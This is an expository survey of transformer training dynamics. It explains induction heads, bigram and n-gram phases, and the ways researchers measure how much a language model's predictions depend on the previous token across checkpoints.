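# How attention becomes selective during transformer training, and how the decline of previous-token dependence is timed against other milestones

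## What does it mean for a transformer to depend on the previous token?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models. Its input is text cut into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters. At each position, it outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Training adjusts the network's weights over many steps to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. It does this by lowering the loss, which is the average negative logarithm of that probability. Researchers often save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at known steps so that they can run the same test on the model at different stages of training.

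Early in training, a transformer's predictions resemble a table of which token tends to follow which. Later they draw on particular tokens further back. "Depends on the previous token" can describe the model's predictions, its internal attention or the text it learns from, and it can be true of one without being true of the others.

### Attention, heads and layers

The model first turns each token into a vector, its embedding. Each layer then adds to the vector at every position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. At the end, a matrix called the unembedding converts the vector into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

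Two kinds of component add to the residual stream. A feed-forward layer (also called an MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately, with no access to the others. Attention is the only component that moves information between positions. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, defined it as

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\mathsf T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

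Each position has a query, a key and a value, which are vectors computed from its residual stream. The rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold these vectors for all positions, and $d_k$ is the length of a key. For each position, attention takes the dot product of its query with every key, divides these scores by $\sqrt{d_k}$, converts them to weights that sum to one, and averages the values using those weights. In a language model, a mask sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity, so each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions.

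An attention head is one such operation, with its own weights. The original translation model stacked six layers and ran eight heads in parallel in each attention layer. Elhage and colleagues point out that the heads in a layer work independently and add their outputs to the residual stream. A head's query and key matrices determine which positions it attends to, and its value and output matrices determine what information it moves from them. A head is selective when it gives some positions or tokens much more weight than a stated baseline would, such as equal weight on all visible positions.

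### Markov order and the bigram model

A random sequence is Markov of order $m$ if its last $m$ tokens are enough to determine the distribution of the next one. In the notation of Makkuva, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024), in *Attention with Markov*,

$$\mathbb{P}(x_{n+1}=j \mid x_1,\dots,x_n)=\mathbb{P}(x_{n+1}=j \mid x_{n-m+1},\dots,x_n)$$

for every possible history. An n-gram model predicts from the preceding $n-1$ tokens, so it has Markov order $n-1$. A bigram model uses only the token just before the one it predicts (order one), and a unigram model uses overall token frequency and ignores the context altogether (order zero). Anyone can compute a bigram table from any corpus by counting pairs, whether or not the corpus is really Markov.

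The same definition applies to a trained model if the model's output probabilities take the place of $\mathbb{P}$. Every transformer has a limited context window and therefore a finite order, so the literal definition is not very informative. Previous-token dependence, the extent to which the previous token alone determines the model's output probabilities, matters more in practice.

A transformer with no attention layers depends completely on the previous token. Elhage and colleagues write such a model as $T = W_U W_E$, which applies the embedding matrix $W_E$ and then the unembedding matrix $W_U$. If the previous token is A, the logits are A's column of this product, so any two texts ending in A get the same prediction.

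The best such a model can do is match the bigram table. Take all the places in the corpus where the latest token is $a$, and let $P(b\mid a)$ be the frequency with which $b$ follows. If the model assigns probability $p(b\mid a)$, its average loss there is

$$-\sum_b P(b\mid a)\log p(b\mid a)=H\big(P(\cdot\mid a)\big)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot\mid a)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid a)\big)$$

The entropy $H$ does not depend on the model. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is never negative and is zero only when $p$ equals $P$. Feed-forward layers may help the model fit the table more closely, but they cannot make it predict better than the table, because each works on one position at a time. Positional information would let the prediction vary with the place in the text, but not with the earlier tokens.

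One attention layer is enough to make a transformer's prediction depend on more than the latest token. Elhage and colleagues show that a one-layer model without feed-forward layers amounts to a bigram model plus a set of "skip-trigrams", in which an earlier token changes what is likely to follow the latest one. For instance, an earlier "keep" can raise the probability of "mind" after "in". The scheme is crude because a head calculates where to attend separately from which tokens to promote. A head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must therefore also raise that of "keep … in bay".

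### Predictions, attention and data

Much of the confusion arises because "previous token" can refer to two different tokens. The model predicts token $t+1$ at position $t$, so the token just before the predicted one is token $t$, which many papers call the current token. The model needs no attention to use this token because it is already in the residual stream at that position. A previous-token head instead attends from position $t$ to position $t-1$, two places before the predicted token.

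Makkuva and colleagues found that a one-layer transformer can predict a first-order Markov chain with very little contribution from attention. They trained the model on strings of 0s and 1s in which a 0 was followed by a 1 with probability 0.2, and a 1 by a 0 with probability 0.3. It reached the lowest possible loss. Across five runs, attention's contribution averaged about 1 percent of the size of the vector leaving the attention block. The rest was the current symbol, carried by the residual stream.

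Larger models trained on real text contain a similar pathway. In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) searched for small sets of weights that reproduce bigram predictions when all other weights except the embeddings and normalisation are set to zero. In Pythia 1B, 0.17 percent of the non-embedding weights were enough for a correlation of 0.96 with the bigram model's token-by-token losses. Most of the weights in these subnetworks are in feed-forward layers, especially the first. Few are in the query and key matrices that determine where heads attend, and Chang and Bergen remark that bigram predictions don't need information from earlier tokens. The full model's predictions differed substantially from bigram predictions by that point in training, so a network can contain a working bigram component without its output being Markov.

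Markov data are a separate matter again, and they do not guarantee Markov predictions. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, drew a new transition table for every training sequence. Within a sequence the next token depends only on the current one, but the model does not know the table and has to estimate it from the context. With $k$ possible tokens and all tables equally likely beforehand, their estimate of the probability that $j$ follows $i$ is

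$$\frac{c_{ij}+1}{N_i+k}$$

where $c_{ij}$ counts how often $j$ has followed $i$ so far and $N_i$ counts all transitions out of $i$. Take two tokens and the sequence 1 2 1 1 2 1. Token 1 has led to 2 twice and to 1 once, so the estimate for 2 coming next is $3/5$. After six 1s in a row it is $1/7$. Both sequences end in 1 and both come from order-one chains, yet the right predictions differ because the counts do.

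A model can also depend on less context than its data do. Makkuva and colleagues trained a model on order-one data with the two flipping probabilities set to 0.5 and 0.8, and made its embedding and output layers share weights. Training settled on an order-zero prediction, in which the probability of a 1 was $0.5/1.3$, or about 0.38, regardless of the latest symbol.

Selective attention also does not have to follow the structure of the data. *Focus and Dilution* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied a chain that either repeats the current token or draws a new one from a fixed distribution with one common token. Nothing before the current token helps to predict the next, yet attention in the paper's one-layer model first concentrated on the common token and later spread out again. The head attended more to this token wherever it stood, not to the position one step back. The paper's theoretical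 model has no residual connection around attention, so even the current token has to pass through the attention average. This probably explains much of the contrast with the negligible attention that Makkuva and colleagues found.

### The induction circuit

In many models, a previous-token head is half of a mechanism that makes predictions less Markov, so it is a mistake to treat the head as a sign of previous-token dependence.

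An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes the basic circuit as two heads in different layers. The previous-token head, in the earlier layer, copies information about the preceding token into each position. The induction head, in the later layer, can then look for positions that follow an earlier occurrence of the current token. A single layer cannot do this in the same way, because its keys come from each token's own embedding and position, which contain no information about which token came before.

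In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) built a task that requires knowledge from both training and the current context. Most of each sequence follows fixed character bigrams from a small Shakespeare corpus. But each of a few trigger characters is always followed by an output character chosen afresh for that sequence, which the model can learn only from the context. From a trigger's second appearance onward, two-layer transformers predicted the output with over 99 percent accuracy when the triggers were the same in every sequence, and 95 percent when they varied. One-layer models reached around 55 percent.

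In the trained two-layer model, the first head always attended to the previous position. In experiments with a simplified version, the model learned the fixed bigrams quickly and the induction mechanism more slowly. So attention to the previous token grows as the model stops relying on the bigram table alone, and using that attention to measure Markov-like prediction would get the direction of the change wrong. Elhage and colleagues similarly write that, without seeing how the two heads combine, "one would totally misunderstand the role of the previous token head".

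### A worked example: A B C A

Suppose that in the training corpus, D follows A with probability 0.8 and B follows A with probability 0.2. The model receives the text A B C A and has to predict the fifth token.

1. The fourth position holds A. The bigram pathway uses only this token and assigns D 0.8 and B 0.2.
2. The previous-token head marks each position with the token before it. Position 2 now carries "B, preceded by A", position 3 "C, preceded by B", and position 4 "A, preceded by C".
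3. The induction head's query at position 4 amounts to "preceded by A". Only position 2 matches, so most of the attention goes there.
4. The head copies the token it finds at position 2, which raises the logit of B.

The two pathways add up in the residual stream, and the outcome depends on their relative strength. If the induction head adds an amount $s$ to the logit of B, the probability of B becomes

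$$\frac{0.2\,e^{s}}{0.2\,e^{s}+0.8}$$

At $s=0$, the probability of B is the bigram value, 0.2. At $s\approx1.39$, B and D are equally likely, and at $s=3$, the probability of B is about 0.83.

If the first token changes so that the text reads E B C A, the latest token is still A, but there is no earlier A to find, and the prediction returns to 0.8 for D. The two texts share their last three tokens but get different predictions because their first tokens differ. Adding tokens between the first B and the final A would move that difference further back, so no fixed Markov order much shorter than the context window describes the head's behaviour.

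In the text A B C A, the attention pattern alone would be a poor guide to whether the prediction depends on the previous token. At position 4, the previous-token head attends to C, which doesn't affect the answer. The head contributes by attending from position 2 to position 1. In the shorter text A B A, the induction head itself would attend one step back, because B is the previous token.

Bietti and colleagues observed that their model often resolved this conflict in favour of the induction head's candidate, but tended to follow the bigrams when that candidate was already among the top bigram predictions. In this example, B is the second most likely successor of A, so it is hard to predict which token the model would favour without running it.

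The two-head circuit is also a simplification. Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers on Markov Data*, describe higher-order induction heads that match the last $k$ tokens. With $k=2$, such a head would have no earlier "C A" to match. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) traces a circuit in which the first feed-forward layer also helps build the second attention layer's queries and keys. In language models, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found heads that copy whole words alongside those that copy single tokens. Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behavior, whatever circuit produces it. On repeated random tokens, the head must attend to what followed earlier occurrences of the current token and raise the logit of the token it attends to.

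### The milestones and the question of timing

A loss drop is a stretch of training in which the loss falls much faster than it did just before. Induction-head formation is the period in which heads begin to pass the behavioural test of Olsson and colleagues. They connect this period with a sharp gain in in-context learning, which is the improvement in prediction that comes from the current input with no change to the weights. Grokking, a term that Edelman and colleagues take from Power and others (2022), is an improvement on test data long after the network has fitted its training data.

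Previous-token dependence could fall before these events, together with them or afterwards, and the mechanisms alone do not determine the order. Skip-trigrams can lower the dependence before any induction head exists, and a previous-token head can form without changing the predictions much until a later head uses its output.

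## How is previous-token dependence measured, and do the measures agree?

Researchers must measure previous-token dependence at every checkpoint to date its decline. Some methods use the model's output probabilities, some use its attention weights, and others record what changes when the text is shortened or part of the model is switched off (ablation). Previous-token dependence is defined in terms of output probabilities, so attention weights and ablations are indirect evidence.

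Suppose training has strengthened the induction head until, after the text A B C A, the model predicts B with probability 0.95 and D with probability 0.05. The bigram table gives B 0.2 and D 0.8. In the earlier formula, this change corresponds to adding $s=\ln 76\approx 4.33$ to the logit of B.

### Distance from an n-gram model

Let $p(b\mid c)$ be the model's probability for token $b$ after context $c$, and let $P(b\mid a)$ be the bigram frequency after $a$, the last token of $c$. One measure of the distance between them is

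$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,P)=\sum_b p(b\mid c)\log\frac{p(b\mid c)}{P(b\mid a)}$$

For A B C A this is $0.95\ln(0.95/0.2)+0.05\ln(0.05/0.8)\approx1.34$ nats, a nat being the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms.

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, used a cross-entropy instead. Their bigram score averages over $n=5{,}000$ fixed positions in the data:

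$$B=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_b P(b\mid a_i)\log p(b\mid c_i)$$

The lowest score a model can reach is the entropy of the bigram table. The paper's model, a two-layer transformer with about 3 million parameters and no feed-forward layers, came closest around step 900, when its score was within 0.3 nats of this minimum. That gap is the average divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,p)$ at that step.

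This divergence is in the opposite direction to the one above, which was 1.34 nats. For A B C A the bigram score is about 2.41 nats, of which 0.50 is entropy and 1.91 is divergence. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,P)$ is infinite if the model gives any probability to a pair that never occurred in the corpus. Softmax gives every pair some probability, so the counts need smoothing. The bigram score stays finite, and it rises most when the model assigns little probability to the tokens that the table favours.

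Counting becomes harder for longer n-grams because most of them are rare. *Attention Head Specialization* (2026) avoids counts by training separate transformers that receive only the last $c$ tokens, then computing the divergence between the main model and each of them. This takes a training run for every value of $c$, and the reference models have errors of their own. Hoogland and colleagues used less compute. Their n-gram score is the model's ordinary loss at position $n$ divided by its loss on the last token of 1,000 common n-grams. The n-grams come from the vocabulary of GPT-2's tokenizer, so many are fragments of single words, such as "L", "in", "ux". A rising score may therefore reflect better spelling more than wider use of context.

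Another measure, used by Chang and Bergen, is the correlation between the model's token-by-token losses and a bigram model's. It uses only the probabilities assigned to the token that actually came next. It is also insensitive to scale, so a model whose losses were all half the bigram model's would correlate perfectly.

All of these numbers measure how closely a model's predictions match the bigram table, not how much they depend on the previous token. A model that gave B a probability of 0.95 after every A, whatever came earlier, would also be 1.34 nats from the table, even though its predictions would depend only on the previous token. An untrained network is also far from the table, because it has learned nothing. The bigram score therefore falls and later rises, and the rise shows declining dependence only if earlier context causes the change in predictions.

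### Dependence on everything before the last token

To isolate the effect of the earlier context, the reference has to be the model's own average behaviour. Let $\bar p(b\mid a)$ be the average of $p(b\mid c)$ over all contexts that end in $a$. Then

$$I(C;\hat Y\mid A)=\mathbb E_c\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid c)\,\|\,\bar p(\cdot\mid a)\big)\Big]$$

is the conditional mutual information between the context $C$ and a token $\hat Y$ drawn from the model's prediction, given the last token $A$. It is zero exactly when the last token fixes the prediction.

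*Measuring and Analyzing Intelligence via Contextual Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that the mutual information between the context and the sampled token equals the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. Grouping contexts by their last token, applying this result within each group, and averaging over the groups gives the mutual information conditional on the last token.

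Suppose the contexts A B C A and E B C A are equally likely, and the model gives B a probability of 0.95 after the first and 0.2 after the second, for an average of 0.575. The entropy of the average is 0.68 nats and the mean of the two entropies is 0.35, so the conditional mutual information is about 0.33 nats. With two equally likely contexts, it could not exceed $\ln2\approx0.69$.

This quantity is also one part of the distance from the bigram table:

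$$\mathbb E_c\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,P)\big]=I(C;\hat Y\mid A)+\mathbb E_a\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar p\,\|\,P)\big]$$

In the example, the average distance is 0.67 nats, of which 0.33 comes from the earlier context and 0.34 from a mismatch between the average prediction and the table. In a well-calibrated model tested on contexts in their natural proportions, the mismatch would be close to zero and the two measures would nearly agree, but they may not agree early in training.

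Conditional mutual information can't distinguish a model that ignores its input from a perfect bigram model, because it is zero for both. Reporting $I(A;\hat Y)$, the information that the last token alone carries about the prediction, separates the two cases. Conditional mutual information is also hard to estimate for rare tokens. With $m$ equally weighted contexts ending in a given token, the estimate for that token cannot exceed $\ln m$, so with a single context it is always zero.

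Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, estimated a related quantity from internal activations. They calculated how much the latest two tokens explain about a model's representations beyond what the latest token explains alone, and did the same for three and four tokens. They found that most of the information in the OLMo2 language models concerned the last four tokens, but caution that the data become sparse at four.

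Activations can hold information that doesn't affect the output. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), a linear readout of the fully trained Pythia 1B's activations predicts bigram log-probabilities with an $R^2$ of 0.82, long after the model's predictions have moved away from the bigram table. Some of this structure may not come from training. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026), Abdullah X trained small transformers on sequences with known hidden states and grouped their activations into four clusters. In the easiest setting, the transitions between clusters diverged from the true ones by 0.114 nats. The divergence was 0.120 nats for an untrained network of the same design, so measures based on activations need an untrained baseline.

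### Cutting the context short

Another approach is to give the model only the last $k$ tokens and compare its loss with the loss on the full text:

$$\Delta_k=\mathbb E\big[-\log p(x_{t+1}\mid x_{t-k+1},\dots,x_t)\big]-\mathbb E\big[-\log p(x_{t+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)\big]$$

With $k=1$, this is the benefit of everything before the last token.

*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* decomposes a token's log-probability exactly into its overall log-frequency plus one term for each step back in the context. Each term is the change in log-probability from adding one more earlier token. After the context A B C A, the terms for the tokens before the final A add up to $\ln(0.95/0.2)\approx1.56$ if the next token is B and $\ln(0.05/0.8)\approx-2.77$ if it is D.

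The loss difference $\Delta_1$ measures how useful the longer context is to the model, so it can be near zero even when the model depends heavily on context that it uses badly. In this example, the longer context lowers the loss by 1.56 nats if B comes next and raises it by 2.77 nats if D comes next. If B comes next 64 percent of the time, these changes cancel on average and $\Delta_1$ is about zero, although the context has moved the prediction 1.34 nats away from the table.

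$\Delta_k$ also depends on the text used for testing. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025) shows that, for a process whose statistics don't change over time, uncertainty about the next token never rises as the context grows. Summed over all context lengths, the excess of this uncertainty over its final level equals the information that the past carries about the future. Two models may therefore differ in $\Delta_k$ simply because one was tested on more predictable text.

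*Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (2026) measures the model's loss and the entropy of its predictions, which is a measure of the model's uncertainty. On books, the entropy fell by 1.3 to 1.4 bits per token as the context grew from sixteen tokens to about 100 kilobytes, and the loss exceeded the entropy by no more than 4 percent at any length. Each measurement is an average over a block of 32 tokens, and the model also reads the earlier tokens in the block, so a context of sixteen tokens grows to 47 by the last prediction. This makes the method unsuitable for isolating the effect of a single previous token.

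Very short contexts create a further problem. A model given a lone A may treat it as the start of a document, so its prediction may differ from the average $\bar p(\cdot\mid A)$ over real contexts. The in-context learning score of Hoogland and colleagues avoids this by leaving the text whole and subtracting the loss at the 50th token from the loss at the 500th. But because the score compares two long contexts, it barely changes when a model goes from using one token to using three.

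### Reading the attention weights

Attention weights are cheap to record and require no table of counts. If $\alpha_{ij}$ is a head's weight from position $i$ to position $j$ in a text of $T$ tokens, the head's attention mass at lag one is

$$M_1=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=2}^{T}\alpha_{i,i-1}$$

Hoogland and colleagues' previous-token matching score is the average attention weight from the last token to the one before it, over 10,000 sequences of random tokens. For their prefix-matching score, they place the pair A B early in a random sequence and a second A later, then measure the attention from the second A to the first.

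Attention entropy measures concentration without specifying a target. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) defines it for a head as

$$H=-\frac1T\sum_{i=1}^{T}\sum_{j}\alpha_{ij}\log\alpha_{ij}$$

Entropy reaches its maximum, $\log i$, when a head attends equally to all $i$ visible positions, so longer texts give higher values unless the researcher divides by this maximum. *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* (2026) makes a similar correction for image patches and reports the distance of attention separately, since a head that attends to nearby patches can still spread its weight thinly among them. Entropy also can't distinguish a head that always attends to the previous token from one that always attends to the first token, because both have zero entropy.

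Selectivity specifies both a target and a baseline. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, defines it as

$$\text{selectivity}=\frac{\text{attention to the target positions}}{1/(T-k)}$$

where $k$ is the number of target positions. Xu assigns a head to a class, such as previous-token or first-token, when its selectivity reaches 30. Membership of a previous-token circuit requires 100. In Xu's induction class the target is the token after the earlier A, not the earlier A itself as in Hoogland and colleagues' prefix-matching score, so even scores for the same kind of head are not interchangeable.

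Attention to a target cannot exceed 1, so the selectivity formula cannot give more than 255 for a text of 256 tokens with one target. Yet Xu reports a selectivity of 27,776 for one previous-token head. Ratios that large are possible if the denominator is instead the average weight that the other positions actually receive, which shrinks towards zero as the head concentrates on the target. Under that definition, a head with half its attention on the target would score 255, and one with 99 percent would score about 25,000. Under either definition, a head passes the threshold of 30 with only 10 to 12 percent of its attention on the target.

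Even an accurate attention weight may reveal little about influence. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, calculate how much a token adds to an attention layer's output $o_i$ in the direction of that output:

$$c_{ij}=\alpha_{ij}\,\frac{\|\tilde v_j\|}{\|o_i\|}\,\cos(o_i,\tilde v_j)$$

Here $\tilde v_j$ is the vector the head would write if it attended only to token $j$. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, attention weights alone explained 5.5 percent of the variance in these contributions. Leaving out the first token, which receives a large share of attention in many models but contributes little, raised the figure to 45 percent. Weight and direction together explained 83 percent.

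Averaging over many texts can also hide what a head does. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that attends from "776" to "1" in the year 1776, from "ability" to "interpret" in a long word, and from one line break to the previous one. The first two are attention to the previous token, but only in particular kinds of text.

### Local maps, distant dependence and the reverse

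Suppose that the heads in both layers of a two-layer model have the following attention map on A B C A, with a row for each attending position:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\1&0&0&0\\0&1&0&0\\0&0&1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

From the second row on, all attention is at lag one. But in the first layer, position 3 receives information about B from position 2. In the second layer, position 4 attends to position 3, so the prediction after the final A can depend on B, two tokens earlier. Each extra layer of lag-one attention lets the prediction depend on a token one position further back.

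Training can produce a much stronger mismatch between attention maps and what the prediction depends on. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) trains a simplified transformer on sequences in which the next token depends on the previous two. Both first-layer heads initially spread their attention evenly. The loss later plateaus while both heads attend to the previous token. Their attention maps are then as local as possible, but the model's prediction depends on transitions throughout the sequence because it uses them to estimate bigram frequencies. As the loss falls again, one head shifts to the token two places back.

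In a large model, Luger and colleagues found a head that attended strongly from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unremarkable "a". An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to the position of that "a" from "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit mentioned earlier in the text. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention to "a" dropped from 0.87 to 0.08. The later head's attention map would not suggest that the Zambian name mattered.

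The opposite mismatch is simpler to construct. Let every text start with the same marker, and let a one-layer model's only head put all its attention on it:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\1&0&0&0\\1&0&0&0\\1&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

This head has zero entropy, and from the third position onward it ignores both the current token and the one before. Measured by distance, its attention is as long-range as possible. But it adds the same vector at every position in every text, so the prediction depends only on the latest token and any positional information. The same would be true of a head that spread its attention evenly over the whole text if its output were close to zero, much as in Makkuva and colleagues' one-layer model.

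### Removing heads

Ablation tests whether the model needs a head. The researcher sets the outputs of a group of heads to zero and records the change $\Delta$ in the loss or accuracy. Removing any heads is likely to disturb a model, so the result needs a comparison with random groups of the same size:

$$z=\frac{\Delta_{\text{chosen}}-\text{mean}(\Delta_{\text{random}})}{\text{s.d.}(\Delta_{\text{random}})}$$

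Heads that duplicate one another complicate the test. In a 51-million-parameter model that had to recall a code word, Xu found that removing any one of four heads left accuracy between 0.60 and 0.83, compared with 0.84 for the intact model. Removing all four reduced it to 0.15.

The measured effect also depends on the metric. In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026), removing nine heads from the final Pythia 1B raised the loss on natural text by only 0.05 nats, but it lowered the correct token's logit by 3 and reduced accuracy from 27.9 to 21.1 percent. Xu also notes that setting outputs to zero is a drastic change that the model has had no chance to adapt to. Replacing them with their average values might give a different result.

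Ablation shows that a component matters, but not whether it makes the model more or less dependent on the previous token. In the sequence A B C A, removing the previous-token head would leave the induction head with nothing to match, so the prediction would return to the bigram values and previous-token dependence would increase.

### Pattern and function at different checkpoints

The measures sometimes move together. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) follows a one-layer transformer with eight heads as it learns a linear map. The loss for one row of the map dropped to zero, and in the same window of training, attention entropy dropped in the two heads that had learned the pattern for that row.

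*Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* compares attention patterns with ablations in larger models. Xu classified heads at the end of training in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which activates about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. At earlier checkpoints, Xu measured the selectivity of the same heads, removed them as a group and compared the damage with that from removing five random groups. The table shows seven of these tests. Effects are in standard deviations, and a positive effect on loss or a negative effect on accuracy means that removing the classified heads did more harm than removing the random groups.

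| Checkpoint | Training tokens | Heads removed | Selectivity | Loss effect | Accuracy effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, step 512 | 1 billion | previous-token | 74 | −5.4 | +1.4 |
| Pythia 1B, step 1,000 | 2 billion | first-token | 3.1 | +2.6 | −1.9 |
| Pythia 1B, step 3,000 | 6 billion | first-token | 8.7 | +3.5 | −8.0 |
| OLMo 1B, step 1,000 | 2 billion | first-token | 0.6 | +0.4 | −6.1 |
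| OLMoE, step 5,000 | 20 billion | first-token | 4.6 | +2.4 | −8.4 |
| OLMoE, step 100,000 | 419 billion | first-token | 29.6 | −0.1 | −6.1 |
| OLMoE, step 200,000 | 838 billion | first-token | 187 | −0.1 | −5.8 |

At step 512, the previous-token heads of Pythia 1B were well past the class threshold of 30, but removing them did no harm. At step 1,000 in OLMo 1B, the heads that would later attend to the first token gave it less attention than the baseline, but removing them cut accuracy sharply. Xu concludes that a head's attention pattern and its function are distinct properties, because either can appear first.

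The evidence that the pattern can come before the function is weaker than the evidence for the reverse order. It comes from one class of heads at one checkpoint of one model, and the selectivity of 74 is below the 100 that Xu requires elsewhere for a previous-token circuit. The result is consistent with the induction mechanism, in which a previous-token head has little effect until a later head uses its output, but Xu did not test that explanation here.

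The first-token heads already have some function early in training in all three models, though in OLMo 1B it shows up in accuracy and hardly at all in the loss. Xu selected these heads by their behaviour at the end of training, so at step 1,000 they may have been useful for something else. *When Do Attention Circuits Form* (Xu, 2026), a companion study of the same three models, reports that some heads change roles in this way, and that those that become attention sinks (heads with most of their weight on the first token) stop mattering under ablation.

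The choice of measure can greatly change the date. In OLMoE, the first-token heads crossed the selectivity threshold of 30 somewhere between 419 and 838 billion tokens, but ablation shows that they already mattered at 20 billion, the earliest checkpoint tested and at least twenty times earlier. In Pythia 1B, the order is reversed, with the previous-token heads crossing the threshold before ablation shows that they matter. Raising the threshold from 30 to 100 would also make their crossing date later. A claim that attention "became selective" at a given step therefore means little without the measure, baseline and threshold used. None of these dates shows when the model's predictions stopped depending mainly on the previous token. Finding that date would require measuring the output probabilities at the same checkpoints.

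## Do language models depend less on the previous token as they train?

Language models trained on ordinary text do come to depend less on the previous token, but only after a period when their predictions move closer to bigram probabilities. Researchers first saw this pattern in the models' output probabilities, and later work has linked it to changes in attention.

### From single words to pairs

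In *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, Chang and Bergen (2021) compared how models and children learn words. They trained two transformers of about 109 million parameters: GPT-2, which predicts the next token, and BERT, which fills in a masked token from the text on both sides. They also trained two LSTMs, an older recurrent design that reads text one token at a time, with one reading left to right and the other in both directions. Training lasted a million steps, with about 200 checkpoints.

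For each of 611 words, they tracked the surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the word where it occurred. The curves started at the value for random guessing. Many then shifted towards the value implied by the word's overall frequency, even when this made the prediction worse. "Lollipop" is so rare that guessing by frequency gives it less probability than guessing evenly among all 30,000 tokens, and an LSTM became worse at predicting it before becoming better.

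They then measured the average divergence between each model's predictions and the unigram and bigram distributions. All four models approached the unigram distribution early on. As they moved away from it, they kept approaching the bigram distribution, then moved away from that too. During the unigram stage, the left-to-right models were roughly 3.86 bits from the bigram distribution, which is how far the unigram distribution is from it. So the first part of the approach to the bigram distribution was mostly a side effect of learning word frequencies.

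Chang and Bergen argue that a transformer has no built-in reason to go through a bigram stage, because its position embeddings start out random and don't at first indicate which tokens are neighbours. This is a good argument for BERT, which must use attention to find the tokens on either side because the position it has to predict contains only a mask. The argument is weak for GPT-2, though. Its input at each position is the token just before the one it has to predict, so it needs no attention to use that token, and it would be odd if such a model did not learn bigrams early.

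### Longer n-grams

Chang, Tu and Bergen (2024) continued this work with five training runs of a 117-million-parameter GPT-2. The models' probabilities were at first most similar to those of unigrams, then bigrams, and so on up to at least five-grams. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) asked whether other kinds of model follow the same sequence.

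They used the Pythia models, a family of transformers with public checkpoints, ranging from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They added GPT-2 models trained on a different corpus, and also trained 18 small models, six each of transformers, Mamba and RWKV. Mamba is a state-space model and RWKV is a modern recurrent network, so neither uses a transformer's attention. Each of these 18 models had 73 checkpoints, and the comparison covered 1,418 model instances in total.

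The test items were 77,999 words in sentences from the web. Each word was at least the fifth in its sentence, and no sentence appeared in any model's training data. For every word, Michaelov and colleagues computed the log-probability under n-gram models with $n$ from 1 to 5, using counts from the language model's training corpus. When a long sequence was missing from the counts, they used Stupid Backoff to fall back on a shorter one. They correlated these values with the language model's log-probabilities at each checkpoint.

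The correlation with unigrams peaked first, and the correlations with longer n-grams peaked later. As the correlation with longer n-grams rose, the correlation with shorter ones fell, and it fell further in larger models. The same succession appeared in the Mamba and RWKV models, so attention alone can't explain it. Michaelov and colleagues note that Belrose and others (2024) found a similar pattern when they measured how far Pythia checkpoints diverged from unigram and bigram models.

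A trigram model still uses the previous word, along with the one before it. The succession therefore shows that the previous word stops being enough, not that it becomes less important. The n-grams also consist of whole words, so the test differs slightly from one for dependence on the previous token.

Michaelov and colleagues also measured how similar each word was in meaning to the words before it, using the cosine similarity between the word's embedding and the average embedding of its context. This measure ignores word order. With one set of embeddings, which was closely tied to word frequency, the measure's correlation with the models' predictions peaked at about the same time as that of unigrams. With another set, which was trained on Wikipedia and less tied to frequency, it peaked at about the same time as that of trigrams. Models may therefore be picking up the general topic of a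 text while their predictions become less like those of a bigram model, although a correlation can't show that they use the topic itself.

### Must any improving model leave the bigram table?

A sceptic could reply that the departure from bigrams is a mathematical certainty. Let $H_2$ be the average entropy of the bigram table, which is the lowest loss that a model can reach from the previous token alone. A model whose loss $L$ is lower than $H_2$ must be using earlier tokens. If its probabilities are accurate for all the contexts that it can tell apart, then

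$$\mathbb E_c\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,P)\big]=H_2-L$$

where $p$ is the model's prediction in context $c$ and $P$ is the bigram distribution. In such a model, the whole distance is conditional mutual information, so every further drop in the loss comes with an equal rise in dependence on earlier context.

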